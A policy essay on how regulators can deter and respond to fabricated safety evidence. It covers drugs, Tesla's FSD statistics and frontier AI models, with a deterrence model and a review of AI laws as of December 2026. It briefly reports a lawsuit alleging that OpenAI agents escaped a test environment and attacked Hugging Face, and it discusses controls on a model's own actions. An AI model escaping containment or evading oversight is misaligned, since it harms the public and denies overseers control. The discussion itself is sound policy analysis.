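Reuters found that Tesla had counted only crashes in which an airbag inflated, but compared them with an American crash rate that included much milder accidents. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and newer cars have more safety features besides FSD. The estimate of 32,000 lives saved assumed that an FSD-equipped Tesla would replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles. Ten of the eleven independent researchers who examined the statistics considered them misleading, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, l'FSD e i numeri che non tornano*.

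Comparing different kinds of crashes can make a car seem much safer than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Teslas using FSD travel 5 million miles per airbag crash, while the average driver travels 700,000 miles per crash of any kind. The Teslas then seem about seven times as safe. But if only one in five of the average driver's crashes inflates an airbag, that driver travels 3.5 million miles per airbag crash, and the Teslas are only about 1.4 times as safe. An auditor could trace every crash in both figures to a genuine report without discovering the mismatch.

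Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, so its position is known only from the letter and the slides. RDW declined to discuss the problems Reuters had identified, but said it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and carries out its own tests on public roads and test tracks. It also said it had validated, tested and audited all the data Tesla collected during testing. It did not say what those data measured, or whether it had assessed the American statistics.

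If RDW's account is right, the misleading figures may not have affected its approval. A regulator that does its own tests is protected against bad evidence, whether the developer invented it or chose it to make the product look good. But even an extensive test programme can't measure rare events well. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car has fewer than one serious crash per 5 million miles, a regulator would have to drive it about 15 million miles without one. For claims about such crashes, the regulator will still depend on the company's records, so it should obtain the individual crash reports and do the comparison itself. A spokesman for the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for a qualified researcher to verify.

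## What each response deters and what it costs the public

A developer tempted to fabricate a test record will consider how likely the regulator is to catch it and what would happen if it did. The regulator's response to one fabrication therefore affects how honest later submissions are. It also affects patients and customers, who may lose a useful product or go on using a dangerous one.

### A simple model of deterrence

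Economists have analysed crime as a calculation of costs and benefits since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In a simple version, a developer gains *G* from a fabrication that nobody catches. With probability *p* the regulator catches it, and the developer then gains nothing and loses *L*. Both amounts are relative to what the developer would have earned by being honest. Its average return is

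(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

so fabrication pays unless *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. If the regulator catches one fabrication in ten, *L* has to exceed nine times *G*.

| Chance of catching the fabrication | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 99 times the gain |
| 5% | more than 19 times |
| 10% | more than 9 times |
| 25% | more than 3 times |
| 50% | more than the gain itself |

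Suppose, with invented figures, that a new AI model will earn $40 million every three months and that fabricating a test record lets the developer release it three months early, so *G* is $40 million. If the regulator discovers the fabrication before release, the developer's average return depends on the response as follows.

| Response | Loss if caught | Average return, 10% chance of being caught | Average return, 50% chance |
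|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out the record and run the missing test | about $0 | +$36 million | +$20 million |
| The same, with a $15 million fine | $15 million | +$34.5 million | +$12.5 million |
| Reject, with release nine months later than an honest developer's | $120 million | +$24 million | −$40 million |
| Reject, with release 30 months later | $400 million | −$4 million | −$180 million |

Partial exclusion on its own hardly deters anyone. A developer caught fabricating evidence has to run the test it should have run anyway, and it releases its model when an honest developer would have. Since it loses almost nothing, fabrication is profitable whenever detection is less than certain. The developer gains even more if the regulator finds out only after release, because it keeps what it has earned in the meantime.

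The $15 million fine costs this developer about as much as five weeks of delay. A more valuable product makes a delay more expensive and the temptation to release early stronger, but a fixed fine stays the same. AI laws cap fines (see "What AI laws now allow a regulator to do"), so a company with a valuable enough model could treat the maximum as a business expense. If the regulator suspends all of a company's applications, as the FDA can, the company also loses income from products unrelated to the false record.

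Re-verification deters mainly through the delay it causes, so faster retesting is a weaker deterrent. If an outside tester could repeat all eleven of this developer's tests in two weeks, the developer would lose only about $6 million in sales. Fast retesting is good for the public, but the regulator would need to combine it with another penalty.

The responses also differ in how they treat a developer that fabricates on a large scale. Suppose a file contains five invented records, each worth the same to the developer, and the regulator has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing each one. If the regulator strikes out only the records it notices, the developer keeps the benefit of 4.5 of them on average. If the regulator rejects the whole file after noticing even one, the developer has a 59 percent chance of keeping the benefit of all five and otherwise keeps none, for an average of about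 three. Re-verification has the same effect if the checks after the first discovery find all the other invented records.

Defenders of partial exclusion can answer that the regulator should add a large fine and take back any profits. A fine moves money from the company to the state, while a 30-month delay also keeps the product from everyone who would have used it. This is a good answer where the law allows fines large enough to deter fabrication. Otherwise, the regulator may have to use delay as a deterrent, which will also harm the public.

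The model treats a company as one person, which can mislead. An engineer who invents a record to meet a deadline may gain a bonus and will bear little of the company's loss. Threatening the company will influence that engineer only if its managers respond by checking records and changing what they reward.

### Severity and the chance of detection

Even in the model, doubling the chance of detection deters fabrication slightly more than doubling the loss. If *p* is 10 percent and *L* is five times *G*, fabrication brings an average return of 0.4*G*. Doubling the loss lowers this to −0.1*G*, while doubling the chance of detection lowers it to −0.2*G* because the developer also keeps its gain less often.

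*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, found that the certainty of being caught deters more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Much of that research concerns policing and prison sentences, so the finding may not apply to companies, which have lawyers and plan years ahead. The evidence on companies is less clear. *What Works?* (2016), a review of corporate crime studies by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, found that single measures had little consistent effect, but combinations of measures did deter. Neither review was about fabricated safety evidence, but together they give a regulator more reason to spend money on inspections than to rely on a severe penalty.

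Harsher penalties can also make fabrication harder to detect. A company that expects to lose everything over one false record has good reason to delete logs, coach witnesses and keep suspicions out of writing. Suppose a regulator that catches 10 percent of fabrications doubles the loss from 9*G* to 18*G*, and companies respond by hiding fabrications well enough to halve the chance of detection. The loss would then have to exceed 19*G* to deter fabrication, so 18*G* would be too little. Chubu's staff rewrote data after the regulator had begun asking about Hamaoka, which shows that a company under investigation may well try to hide more.

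### Credit for self-reporting

Severe consequences can also discourage honest managers from reporting fabrication. Suppose a company's own auditors find that an employee invented a record. Rejection would cost the company $360 million whether it confessed or the regulator found out, and the company puts the chance of discovery at 10 percent. Staying silent would then cost $36 million on average, a tenth of the cost of confessing.

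The regulator can make confession cheaper or silence more expensive. Doubling the loss for companies that conceal a known fabrication raises the average cost of silence to $72 million. If whistleblower protection also raises the chance of discovery to 50 percent, silence costs $360 million on average, the same as confession without any credit. Even a small reduction for confessing would then make confession the cheaper choice.

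The FDA's 1991 policy gives companies little reason to come forward because it has no general exception for those that cooperate. The agency's reasoning is sound when applied to the evidence, since confessing to a false study doesn't make it true. But a regulator can reduce a cooperating company's fine and still give the false study no weight.

The EPA separates the two in its current audit policy, issued in 2000. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid all of the punitive part of the fine. A company that meets the other conditions without a systematic audit can avoid 75 percent of that part. The EPA may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and it gives no such credit for repeated violations or those that caused serious harm. In the model's terms, the company gives up *G* but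 escapes much of *L*.

American antitrust law is more generous, because the first cartel member to confess and cooperate can escape criminal prosecution. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that after the leniency programme was expanded in 1993, the authorities discovered more cartels at first and then fewer than before the expansion, as one would expect if leniency exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Leniency works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that fabricated evidence alone has no such fear, but a regulator could create it by offering credit separately to the developer's employees and contract laboratories.

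Companies might also confess to small violations to look trustworthy. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined this possibility and found that American firms improved their compliance after disclosing environmental violations and committing to police themselves. These firms may have been better run to begin with, so the study doesn't prove that the credit caused the improvement.

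A regulator could reduce fines and bans for a developer that reports fabricated safety evidence before anyone asks and hands over all its logs, provided no senior manager ordered the fabrication. The regulator should still remove the false record and check the developer's other records. It could also put that developer at the front of the queue for re-verification, which the developer might value more than a smaller fine and which would not lower the standard of evidence.

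AveXis waited until after Zolgensma's approval to report its manipulated mouse data. If a regulator gives full credit only for reports that arrive before its decision, companies have a reason to report problems while the information can still change that decision.

### India's debarment rule

India recently added a penalty that doesn't depend on what happens to the application. On 6 August 2026 its health ministry announced an amendment to the Drugs Rules, 1945, which govern licences to import, make and sell medicines. *Centre Tightens Drug Approval Norms, Empowers Regulators To Debar Firms* (Debroy, 2026) reports that until then, a company that submitted fabricated data faced only rejection of its application or cancellation of its existing licences. Licensing authorities can now also debar it from filing new applications for a period that depends on the nature and gravity of the violation.

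The authority must first send the company a notice to show cause, which asks why it should not be debarred, and must record its reasons in writing. The company then has 30 days to appeal to the central or state government, which may hold an inquiry and give it a hearing. The amendment introduces debarment in seven places, but *Asia-Pacific Roundup* (Taylor, 2026) found a paragraph on appeals in only six of them. In the October 2025 draft, published in full in *Health Ministry Drafts Rule to Debar Pharma Applicants* (Roy, 2025), rule 122DBA was the provision without one.

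Debarment also applies when someone acting for the applicant submitted the false document. An official told Debroy that this would prevent companies from blaming consultants or outside agencies. The FDA's rule on agents is similarly strict.

The rule could cause two problems. First, it covers "misleading" documents as well as fake and fabricated ones, so a company could in principle face the same ban for a flattering comparison as for an invented trial. The licensing authority would have to distinguish between the two by adjusting the length of the ban. Second, the ministry's statement, as Mint quoted it, describes debarment as a ban on further applications to the state or central authority concerned, but the definition that Taylor quotes is broader and covers exclusion from importing, making or selling drugs, "for a specified period or permanently". If authorities applied that definition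 literally, debarment could take existing medicines off the market, which is much harsher than refusing new applications.

On the narrower reading, debarment lets a regulator judge the product on the evidence and punish the company separately. Suppose the regulator in the eleven-record case authenticates some of the records, has the other tests repeated and finds the model safe enough. It can then approve the model and still ban the developer from filing new applications for a year. Without that power, a regulator that wanted to punish the developer might be tempted to reject a model that had passed every genuine test.

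The separation isn't complete, because debarment also protects reviewers from new submissions from people they have reason to distrust. But banning a company's future applications also deprives patients of any good medicine it would have submitted, so the authority should be able to make exceptions for products that people urgently need.

The ministry says it intends the amendment to deter misconduct, but the rule is too new for anyone to know whether it does. It increases what a company loses if caught, but doesn't make getting caught more likely. If Nagin's finding applies to drug companies, better laboratory inspections would probably deter more.

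### Synapse, Synchron and Panexcell

When a product is already in use, the regulator has to decide what people should do with it until better evidence arrives. American and European regulators made different decisions in three cases involving Indian contract laboratories. Synapse Labs, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Laboratories had all run bioequivalence studies, which compare a generic medicine with the original.

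The FDA used its strongest language about Synapse. In its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), the agency said that unexplained anomalies indicated that data "were falsified". Its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021) had described misconduct and invalid data at Panexcell and Synchron. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Panexcell Clinical Laboratories*, European inspectors at Panexcell had found exceptionally similar samples from different patients and an employee who recorded the wrong room temperature. The European agency described only irregularities at Synapse and Synchron. Some of the faulty studies in these cases may therefore not have been fabricated.

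The FDA treated all three laboratories much as it later treated Raptim. It told drug companies to repeat any studies essential for approval elsewhere. The affected drugs stayed approved, but the agency changed the generics' rating to "BX", which means it doesn't recommend substituting them automatically. In the Synapse case, it also gave companies with approved drugs the same 30 days to choose between new studies and withdrawal.

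EMA instead asked whether each medicine had adequate evidence from another source. For Panexcell, it found none that did, so it recommended suspending all of them on 24 July 2020 (EMA, *Panexcell*). For Synchron, it let a small number of medicines stay on the market in May 2022, and accepted an alternative study for eight more when companies asked it to look again. It recommended suspending the remaining 100 or so (EMA, *Synchron*).

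Synapse was the largest case. EMA reviewed more than 400 medicines and found sufficient evidence for around 35 (EMA, *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*, 2023). Almost 400 others faced suspension (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *EMA committee recommends suspension of almost 400 medicines owing to flawed studies*). Some of these may not have been on sale, because the review also covered medicines awaiting approval. EMA cleared one more medicine in March 2024, and the European Commission made the decision binding that May (EMA, *Synapse*).

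| Laboratory | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Panexcell | September 2021: repeat the studies, drugs stay approved with a BX rating | July 2020: suspend every medicine relying on its studies |
| Synchron | September 2021: the same | September 2022: suspend around 100 medicines, keep a small number |
| Synapse | June 2024: the same | March 2024: suspend almost 400 medicines, keep around 36 |

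European countries could postpone the suspension of a Synapse medicine for up to two years if they had no alternative to it, but the company had to submit new data within one year. Countries could also postpone suspensions for critical Synchron medicines. The agency announced no such exception for Panexcell, saying that several alternatives were available.

American and European regulators both rejected the laboratory's studies and would consider evidence from elsewhere, but they disagreed about who should bear the risk until that evidence arrived. Under the American approach, patients keep taking a drug that may deliver too much or too little of its active ingredient. Under the European approach, they have to switch drugs, or go without if national authorities misjudge the alternatives.

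The EMA reported no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness in any of the three cases, and the FDA found no sign of new safety problems. This is only mildly reassuring, because if a generic epilepsy drug delivered a fifth less of its ingredient and a patient had a seizure, a doctor might well blame the epilepsy rather than the drug. The FDA investigates complaints that a generic works differently from the original, but someone has to suspect the drug before complaining.

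The European approach seems better where patients can easily change to an equivalent medicine, since switching removes the doubt with little disruption. Where they can't, the American approach is safer for most of them. Europe makes exceptions for this reason, and the one-year deadline keeps an exception from becoming permanent approval without evidence.

A drug rated BX loses automatic substitution, which probably reduces its maker's sales, so the American response also deters somewhat, though much less than a suspension. Either penalty falls on a drug company that may have been deceived, and gives it a reason to choose its next laboratory more carefully.

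American patients had trouble finding out whether their medicine was affected. A company's choice of laboratory is confidential by law, so the FDA could not name the drugs. It told patients to look up their medicine's rating, but warned that many drugs have a BX rating for other reasons. The European agency published lists of the affected medicines. An AI regulator with the power to do so should name the affected products, because customers can't protect themselves if they don't know that the evidence for a product is in doubt.

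The FDA says it inspected Synchron and Panexcell in November 2019 but did not announce the change in the drugs' equivalence ratings until September 2021. For those 22 months, pharmacists had no notice from the agency that the drugs' equivalence was in doubt. A regulator that needs time to prove fabrication could warn users in the meantime that a serious question is unresolved.

### Interim restrictions on AI models

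A regulator's options while it checks the evidence for an AI model depend on who controls the copies of the model. The restriction it chooses should also depend on what the invented test was supposed to measure, since a made-up result about how a model handles medical questions doesn't call for the same restriction as one about its ability to attack computer networks.

If the developer hasn't released the model, the regulator can withhold permission until somebody has verified the evidence. Customers miss out on the improvement over the models they already have, which may be small for most uses and large for a few, such as medical research. For those few uses, the regulator could allow a limited trial with named users, no internet access and a fixed end date. It should also forbid the developer from training or modifying the version under review.

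Customers reach a deployed service over the internet, while the model stays on computers that the developer controls. The developer can change the service for everyone within hours, so the regulator has more choices than a drug regulator does. If the fabricated evidence concerned cyberattacks, the developer could stop the model from running code or browsing websites and keep the rest of the service running. It could also stop accepting new customers, or move existing ones back to an earlier model whose safety evidence is sound, much as a patient can switch to another generic drug.

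Some customers may have built the newer model into a hospital's systems or an emergency service, where a sudden change could be dangerous. The regulator could follow the European exception for critical medicines and let those customers keep the service for a fixed period, with extra monitoring, while requiring the developer to submit genuine test results well before the period ends. The period might be days or weeks, rather than the year medicines need, because testers can repeat many AI tests quickly. If the missing evidence concerned a severe danger that no partial restriction could contain, the regulator should order the developer to stop serving all other customers immediately.

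A weaker response, equivalent to the BX rating, could leave the service running but forbid the developer to advertise the safety claim that depended on the fabricated record, and require it to tell customers. A bank that had relied on the claim could then do its own tests or change supplier. This protects customers who can judge the risk themselves, but not people a customer might use the model to attack.

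Internal use needs separate restrictions, because taking a model off sale doesn't stop the developer's staff from using it. Staff may have given the model access to the company's code, its computers or the training of its next model. While the evidence is in doubt, the regulator could require the developer to have a person approve each consequential action the model takes, to cut the model's access to the internet and the company's most sensitive files, and to keep logs that neither the model nor the testing team can edit. These restrictions slow the developer's work, and the public loses little in the short term. But the regulator would struggle to detect violations without inspectors or informants inside the company.

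A regulator has the fewest options when a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model, alter it and pass on copies. The regulator can ask the developer and major hosting sites to stop distributing the weights, which limits new copies but does not affect existing ones. It can require cloud companies that offer the model as a service to restrict it, as it can with any other service. It can also publish its doubts about the safety evidence and the results of any repeated tests, so that people who run the model can add safeguards. Someone who wants to misuse the model will ignore the warning and may learn from the results, so the regulator should withhold details that would help an attacker.

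Nobody can recall published weights, so a rejection after release mostly punishes the developer and does little to protect the public. By then, the developer has also received much of the benefit of releasing early. A regulator with authority over such a release should put most of its effort into checks before publication, and ask for authenticated logs or independent repeat tests of the most severe dangers.

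## What AI laws now allow a regulator to do

The FDA and Japan's NRA can respond to a fabricated record by withholding permission. AI regulators mostly can't, because California and the EU let a developer release a frontier model without permission once it has prepared certain documents and published some of them. If a regulator finds an invented test record in those documents, it has no application to refuse, and the model is probably already in use.

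### Approval and disclosure

A law that requires approval keeps a product off the market while its safety is in doubt. When a law requires only disclosure, the model stays on sale despite the same doubt, and the authorities must establish a violation before they can penalise anyone. The argument for rejecting the whole safety case is therefore much weaker under a disclosure law, because it depends on the developer having to prove safety.

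The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Developers of general-purpose models need no approval, but the European Commission can intervene after release. Companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must assess them against the Act's requirements before sale. Most will do this themselves and sign a declaration. For a minority of systems, including some that identify people by their faces, an independent certifier called a notified body may have to issue a certificate first. This is the closest the Act comes to the FDA's system. The duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

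The table compares the main laws as of December 2026.

| Law | False safety evidence | Who investigates | Maximum fine | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to official requests | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
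| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Penalises the same kinds of reply | Notified bodies and national authorities | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | Suspension or withdrawal of a certificate, or removal from the market |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Penalises false statements | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Bans deceptive claims | Federal Trade Commission | Usually none for a first violation | Only through an order against the company |

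If an authority finds that part of a developer's evidence was fabricated, none of these laws has a rule on how much weight to give the rest.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an official to read any of these documents before they are published.

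*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the approach is to trust companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the weaker part of this approach when evidence may be fabricated, because SB 53 creates no inspectors and requires no agency to repeat a test.

The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law makes an exception if the developer both acted in good faith and made a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly repeated an employee's invented result but never checked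 the logs might not qualify.

Legislators added that exception to meet objections from the bill's opponents. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the ban further. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an invented test of whether a model would help a human hacker may fall outside this part of the ban. The Attorney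 General might still be able to act if a large developer had promised the test in its framework.

A large developer that fails to follow its framework commits a separate violation, to which the good-faith exception doesn't apply. If the framework promised a test that nobody ran, the Attorney General could rely on the missing test without proving that anyone lied about it. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a company with revenue of $400 million could break the ban without owing a penalty under SB 53.

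Even for large developers, the penalty is small compared with the value of an early release. The developer in the earlier deterrence example gained $40 million by releasing its model three months early. Under SB 53, it would keep that money and pay at most $1 million per violation. Even if the Attorney General caught every violation, a court would have to find more than 40 to make the fabrication unprofitable.

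### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

SB 53 leaves older remedies in place, some of them stronger. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He brought two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

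The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. Giving misleading assurances, as the state alleges here, is different from inventing a test record, but a prosecutor could use the same law against either. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). No court has ruled on the claims.

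The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. It would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53, but a court can count many violations in one case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted each of the company's misleading communications as a separate violation.

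The state is also seeking a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models. In principle, a judge could use the same power to keep a model off the market until someone repeats its safety tests. The Attorney General can't order that under SB 53 alone. Nobody appears to have asked a court for such an order over fabricated records.

The dispute also suggests that regulators could struggle to obtain the logs behind a doubtful test. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records that Bonta served the company with a subpoena in late September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,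 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The Commission has much more direct authority than California's Attorney General. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over the documentation it must keep on a general-purpose model, including its evaluation results, and any further information needed to check compliance. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

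This penalty applies only to false replies to a request from the Commission, so it doesn't yet cover a developer that wrote an invented result into its documentation before anyone asked for it. The Commission could instead argue that the developer had broken its duty to document its tests or, for the most capable models, its duty to evaluate them properly. Those breaches carry the same maximum fine as a false reply.

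Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's information is insufficient or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The evaluators can ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply (Article 101).

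A regulator could do much of the re-verification with these powers, but the articles don't set out a procedure for it. They have nothing like the FDA's instructions on when to suspend and resume a review. Article 93 also doesn't mention temporary restrictions during an inquiry, although the power to restrict a model's availability could reasonably include them.

Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models around the time of release. The report is supposed to include evaluation results, with random samples of what testers asked and how the model responded. The AI Office can check those samples even if it has no reason to suspect a problem, though the developer doesn't need the office to approve the report.

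### Certificates for high-risk systems

A notified body has more control because the product can't lawfully go on sale without its certificate. It can demand more evidence or tests, and it can run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it. It can also refuse the certificate, giving reasons. Article 45 requires it to inform other notified bodies of refusals, which makes it harder for a developer to take the same file to a less careful one.

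Article 44 requires a notified body to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate it has issued if the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. Fabricated evidence isn't a separate ground for suspension, but the notified body would probably reason that a system documented with an invented test doesn't comply, because the Act requires accurate technical documentation. The developer might answer that it had corrected the problem by running the missing test. If that counted as a fix, Article 44 would tend to produce partial exclusion, because a developer could keep its certificate by replacing the one false record.

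The certifier could prevent this by requiring the logs of the other tests before accepting the correction. Article 44 requires proportionality, which should allow a stricter response to a lie than to a mistake, but the Act doesn't specify how the two differ.

### New York, Illinois and the new audit laws

Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek penalties for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers. The version of the bill that the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that version as banning the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and setting penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later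 ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban, reduced the penalties and brought the law much closer to California's.

That ban would have let a prosecutor argue that a developer couldn't use invented tests to defend its release as reasonably safe. Under the amended law, which drops the ban, the prosecutor has to focus on the false statement, as in California.

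Illinois has also followed California's approach, but its SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to the original logs might find an invented record that a state official reading a published summary would miss ("Whether checking can find the fabrications that remain" covers the access needed). Adding audits turns a disclosure law into an approval law only if the developer has to wait for the auditor's agreement before releasing the model.

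California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to obtain independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). These audits could expose fabricated evidence about how a chatbot interacts with children, but they don't replace the catastrophic-risk audits that legislators removed from SB 53.

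### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims in most industries. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a developer advertised that its model had passed eleven safety tests, the FTC could ask for the evidence behind all eleven. The developer's position is therefore closer to a drug applicant's than it is under SB 53.

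The FTC took this approach in a 2025 settlement with Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado had claimed 98 percent accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53 percent on general-purpose text. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without reliable evidence but let it keep selling the product. The FDA's "BX" rating similarly withdraws a claim while leaving the product available.

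The agency's main weakness is that it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks an order. It also has no power to approve models before release, and its authority over deceptive claims is better suited to a published report than to a confidential file that only a regulator has seen.

Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over potential safety risks from their products. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was reportedly preparing formal demands that would compel executives to hand over documents and testify. The FTC hasn't accused any of the companies of fabricating test records, but such demands could uncover fabrication.

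### Rejection without an application

A regulator with no application to refuse could still reject a developer's entire safety report. In California, the best legal argument for this rests on SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish a "compliant document" by the time it releases a model. The Attorney General could argue that a report containing an invented result doesn't comply, so the developer has released its model without the required report. The developer would then have to publish a new report, much as a drug company has to submit a new application, but unlike the drug company, it could keep selling in the meantime unless a judge stopped it.

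A court might decide that a false report still meets SB 53's reporting requirements, because the law lists what a report must contain and deals with false statements in a separate clause. Only the clause on false statements would then apply. The penalty for a single violation would be the same, but the developer would have no clear duty to replace the report.

The Commission can request that a developer withdraw a model, and a Californian judge might order it. The FTC has gone further in other cases by making companies delete AI models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built with users' photographs. A fabricated safety test, however, plays no part in building the model it describes, so deletion would be hard to justify as a remedy. Restricting the model until someone has tested it would be a less drastic way to deal with the danger.

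Governments can also respond as customers. A hospital or defence ministry that requires safety evidence from its suppliers can reject the whole report and buy another model, without proving a violation of any AI law. This protects only that customer, but losing large public contracts could cost a developer more than a fine.

### The eleven records in California

Suppose the developer in the eleven-record case has revenue above $500 million and released its model with a report saying that the model passed all eleven tests. The invented test concerned help with a biological weapon. Courts have had little time to interpret SB 53, so "settled" in the steps below means that the legal text is clear.

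1. The developer didn't need permission, so the release itself was lawful if it published the required documents on time. *Settled.*
2. An employee who assesses the model's risks tells the Attorney General that nobody ran the test. The developer may not retaliate if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that it had broken SB 53. *Settled.*
3. The Attorney General subpoenas the logs of all eleven tests. *Settled*, although the developer may dispute how much it has to produce.
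4. He claims that the report was materially false. SB 53 doesn't define "materially". The developer will say that the other ten passes supported the same conclusion, and he will reply that the report gave a false account of what anyone had tested. *Interpretation.*
5. The managers plead good faith because only one employee knew. The law doesn't specify whether that employee's knowledge counts as the company's, or how carefully managers must check a record before they can reasonably repeat it. *Interpretation.*
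6. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation. *Settled.* Whether one report containing one invented result is a single violation, or whether the broken promise in the framework adds another, is a matter of *interpretation.*
7. SB 53 contains no power to discount the other ten records, order new tests or suspend the model. *Settled.* The Attorney General could ask a judge to do the last two under the Unfair Competition Law. *Interpretation.*

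This process may end with the state collecting a penalty without anyone finding out whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

### The eleven records in the EU

Now suppose that the same developer has released the model in the EU, where it is in the category that carries systemic risk.

1. The developer needed no approval, but it had to notify the Commission that the model belonged to this category, evaluate it and document the results. *Settled.*
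2. The AI Office asks for the eleven records and the logs behind them. *Settled.*
3. The developer sends the invented record in reply. The Commission can fine it if it acted intentionally or negligently. *Settled.* If the developer withdraws the record before replying, the Commission has to rely on the duties to evaluate and document. *Interpretation.*
4. The AI Office has the missing test run and the other ten repeated. It may evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient, and a file with an invented record and ten unchecked ones seems to qualify. *Interpretation*, but a strong one.
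5. The Commission requests that the developer restrict the model until the results arrive. Article 93 allows such requests "where necessary and appropriate". The developer could argue that a lie about one test doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and could take the dispute to the EU's courts. *Interpretation.*
6. The AI Office decides how much to trust the outside laboratory's study and the monitoring plan. The Act has no rule for this, so the choice between full and reduced weight is left to its judgement. *Settled* only in the sense that nothing in the text limits the choice.

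The Commission can take all these steps without first asking a judge, and by the fourth it should know much more about the model. The fifth step is the most important for public safety and the least certain legally. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by publishing guidance in advance on when it will treat fabricated evidence as sufficient reason for a temporary restriction.

### What the texts leave out

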